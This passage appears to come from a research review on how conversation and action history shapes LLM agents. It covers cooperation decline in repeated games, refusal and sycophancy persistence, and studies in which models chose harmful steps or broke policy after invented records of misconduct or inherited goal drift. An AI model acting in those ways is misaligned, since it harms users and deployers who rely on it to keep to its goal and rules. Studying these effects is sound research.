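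Liu and colleagues tested seven open models in the public goods game and three two-player games. They ran each combination three times, for 500 rounds per run. The agents reasoned in writing before each choice and could see between 0 and 80 of the most recent rounds.

In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, the agents cooperated less as the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 80. Liu and colleagues call this the memory curse. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 90% or higher at every length from two rounds up. These are some of the results:

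| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3% | 93% | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15% | 38% | 39% | 35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Seeing a few past rounds helped a lot, since an agent that can't see them can't reward or punish anyone for earlier behavior. The size of the later decline varied, and the 18 cases include Mistral-7B's loss of three points in the trust game. Results also differed by game. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma with up to 80 rounds visible, but almost stopped cooperating in the trust game.

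The agents' reasoning suggests how they got stuck. In one trust game with 80 visible rounds, Gemma-3-12B noted that its partner always defected and concluded that "No change in strategy is warranted". It described its own defection as mirroring the partner. But the partner was a copy of the same model and may have been mirroring too, in which case neither would cooperate until the other did. With two visible rounds, Gemma had switched to cooperation to break the pattern.

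Liu and colleagues also mixed agents that saw different amounts of history in the public goods game. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent saw 2 rounds and its two partners saw 80, it contributed 38% of the time, compared with 5% for its partners. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 71% and 49%. The gap was at most five percentage points in the other three models.

### Replacing the record with cooperation

To separate length from content, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. Only the latest rounds were real. These are the cooperation rates:

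| Model | 2 real rounds only | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 40 invented, 40 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 10% | 84% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 36% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% | 97% | 32% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45% | 2% | 88% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 45% | 29% |

The length of the record can't explain the recovery, because the agents still saw 80 rounds. All five models even cooperated more with 78 invented rounds of cooperation added than with two real rounds alone. Part of the increase probably came from feedback, since the invented rounds led both players to cooperate, which then added more cooperation to the real rounds they saw.

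This shows that content matters, but not that the agents were biased. Seventy-eight rounds of cooperation would be strong evidence of a reliable partner, and a sensible player who believed the record would also cooperate. The invented rounds changed both players' moves, so the agents could have been responding to their partner's conduct or copying their own. Changing only one player's moves would help distinguish these two explanations.

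### Written reasoning and forward-looking training

Liu and colleagues then told the agents to give only their choice, without written reasoning. With 80 visible rounds, this raised cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations, lowered it in 4 and left it unchanged in 7. The largest change was in Llama-3.3-70B, which cooperated in 7% of its trust game choices with reasoning and 100% without it. But in the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

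Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning amplifies the memory curse because the agents often list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. That may be true in some games, but part of reasoning's effect on cooperation doesn't depend on history. In the prisoner's dilemma with no visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 36% of the time with reasoning and 100% without it. Removing the reasoning also didn't always stop cooperation from falling as more rounds became visible. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game still fell from 91% with 2 visible rounds to 2% with 80.

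Stable and declining combinations differed in the wording of their reasoning. Liu and colleagues counted forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "mutual benefit", and terms about risk or past patterns, such as "betray" and "consistently". With 80 visible rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the counted terms in the ten stable combinations and 34% in the other 18.

To test whether such reasoning sustains cooperation, they trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose in all four games:

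| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 50% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Trust game | 35% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 17% | 96% |

The training carried over to three games it didn't include, so the model learned more than which label to choose in one game. However, Liu and colleagues selected the examples for their style of reasoning, and 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to always cooperate. Against copies of itself, constant cooperation would look the same as good judgement, but a partner who always defects could exploit it. A game against such a partner would show whether the model can still withdraw cooperation when it should.

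### Which past moves are easiest to recover

An early defection could have a lasting effect if the model represents some rounds more strongly than others. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looked for such differences with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a fact from a model's internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B played a repeated game with two choices per round, and its prompt listed every earlier move. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activity at round 15 to recover the opponent's move in each earlier round.

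The probe learned to identify the opponent's first and latest moves almost perfectly after about 20 passes through its training data, but took longer to learn the moves in the middle. The opponent chose its moves at random with fixed probabilities, so their order contained no useful information, and an ideal player would have given them all equal weight.

A probe can recover information that the model doesn't use. Sobotka and colleagues tested a related case by changing the models' internal activity to match a different belief about the opponent's strategy. This moved the models' choices in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers didn't test individual moves this way. An edited-history test could do so by moving a single defection from the middle of the record to the start and measuring the next choice.

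These results also suggest why an agent might be slow to forgive. Llama's internal estimate of its opponent's type changed by about the right amount after each early move, but by too little in later rounds. If the same happens in a social dilemma, a partner who starts cooperating late would influence the agent less than one who cooperates early.

### Habits that persist across a conversation

Past conduct can also carry over when there is no partner to reward or punish. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied three habits in conversations: hallucination, refusal and sycophancy. Hallucination here means any wrong answer to a factual question, and sycophancy means following the user's confidence or doubt instead of the facts. They tested Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of questions for each habit. Each conversation consisted of questions on similar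 topics, and the model's own replies stayed in the context.

They described each conversation as a Markov chain with two states, depending on whether the latest reply showed the habit. In such a chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. These are the average probabilities for one set of harmful requests:

| Latest reply | Refuses next | Answers next |
|---|---|---|
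| Refused | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Answered | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The measure of persistence is the trace, which is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state:

trace = P(refuse | refused) + P(answer | answered) = 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57

If the latest reply made no difference, both rows of the transition matrix would be identical and the trace would be 1. The trace exceeded 1 by 0.57, so the model was 57 percentage points more likely to refuse after a refusal than after an answer. In a Markov chain, this difference shrinks by the same factor every turn, to 32 points after two turns (0.57²) and 6 points after five (0.57⁵). Simhi and colleagues found that replies from two or three turns back had a small additional effect, so the real influence may fade more slowly.

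The trace was 1.12 and 1.13 for the two sets of factual questions, 1.14 and 1.33 for sycophancy, and 1.57 and 1.59 for refusal. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.99 and 1.40 on the factual and sycophancy questions.

Some of this persistence does not come from the history. A model with no memory would also tend to refuse two similar harmful requests in a row, or to get two questions wrong on a topic it knows little about. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the traces fell to between 1.00 and 1.12. They conclude that habits persist mainly when the topic stays the same, but the fall could also mean that similar questions, rather than the history, had produced most of the persistence.

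To address this, they compared Llama-3.1-8B's replies to the same questions after different earlier replies. The traces were about 1.03 for hallucination, 1.05 and 1.17 for refusal, and 1.13 and 1.20 for sycophancy. This is better evidence that the history matters, although the rest of the conversation could differ too. The low hallucination trace means that a single earlier wrong answer made little difference here, whereas self-conditioning was stronger when the running-sum record contained many wrong totals.

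Simhi and colleagues also looked for persistence inside the models. They averaged the internal activity at the start of replies that showed a habit and at the start of replies that didn't, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal but only 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles went with higher traces (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

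They call this a "geometric trap", but acknowledge that the correlation doesn't show that the angle causes the persistence. Their shuffled conversations give a reason to doubt that it does, because most of the persistence disappeared while the angles stayed about the same. The angle may instead measure how clearly the model distinguishes a refusal from an answer.

When a model did switch states, its internal activity turned an average of only 77% of the way from one state to the other. The shortfall could be a remnant of the previous reply, but two similar questions would also produce similar activity. When the questions were shuffled, the activity turned about 89% of the way.

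### After recorded misconduct

If refusing makes further refusals more likely, misconduct in the record might also lead to more misconduct. The most carefully controlled experiment on this is *Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), which asked eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters to decide for a character with a good, neutral or bad past. In one case, Alex has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. Only the character's past varied between versions of the prompt, and it was unrelated to the decision.

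A good past most clearly affected the next decision, making the most honest or considerate option more likely. A bad past usually had little effect. The difference between the two was largest in Gemma 2 9B, at 15.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 24.6), and practically zero in the smallest model. In one model, Ministral 8B, a bad past made the good option more likely. These results give little support to the idea that one bad act leads to another, at least for small models and described characters.

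La Cava and Tagarelli also attributed the same past to a different named person. This weakened its effect in four models, which suggests that it matters whose past it is. But in three models, the other person's past still shifted the choice, so some of the effect may come from the description itself.

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) used records closer to an agent's. Each of 100 scenarios listed three earlier actions, and the model then chose between two safe and two harmful next steps. When all three earlier actions were harmful and the instructions were neutral, the flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose a harmful step. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose one in 76% of scenarios, or 47% when the options appeared in other orders. These runs didn't include a harmless record for comparison, so they don't show how much of Gemini's behaviour came from the history.

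Rodríguez Salgado varied the record of past actions in tests where the instructions also asked for consistency with past conduct. When all three recorded actions were safe, no model chose a harmful action in more than 8% of scenarios. When one was harmful, Gemini's rate rose from 4% to 100%, while GPT-5.5's stayed at 3% or below. When two were harmful, GPT-5.5's rate reached 76%. Recorded misconduct can therefore have a very large effect, but the instruction also gave the models a reason to continue it. All the records were invented and the models had reasoning switched off where possible, so an agent's own misconduct might have a different effect.

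The misconduct in an agent's record can also come from another model. In a simulated stock-trading task, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models mostly kept to their assigned goal on their own. When they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, they often drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports that even a correct decision on one item can make an agent more likely to break the rules on a similar item. For example, an agent that rightly approves one refund might then approve a similar request that the company's policy forbids.
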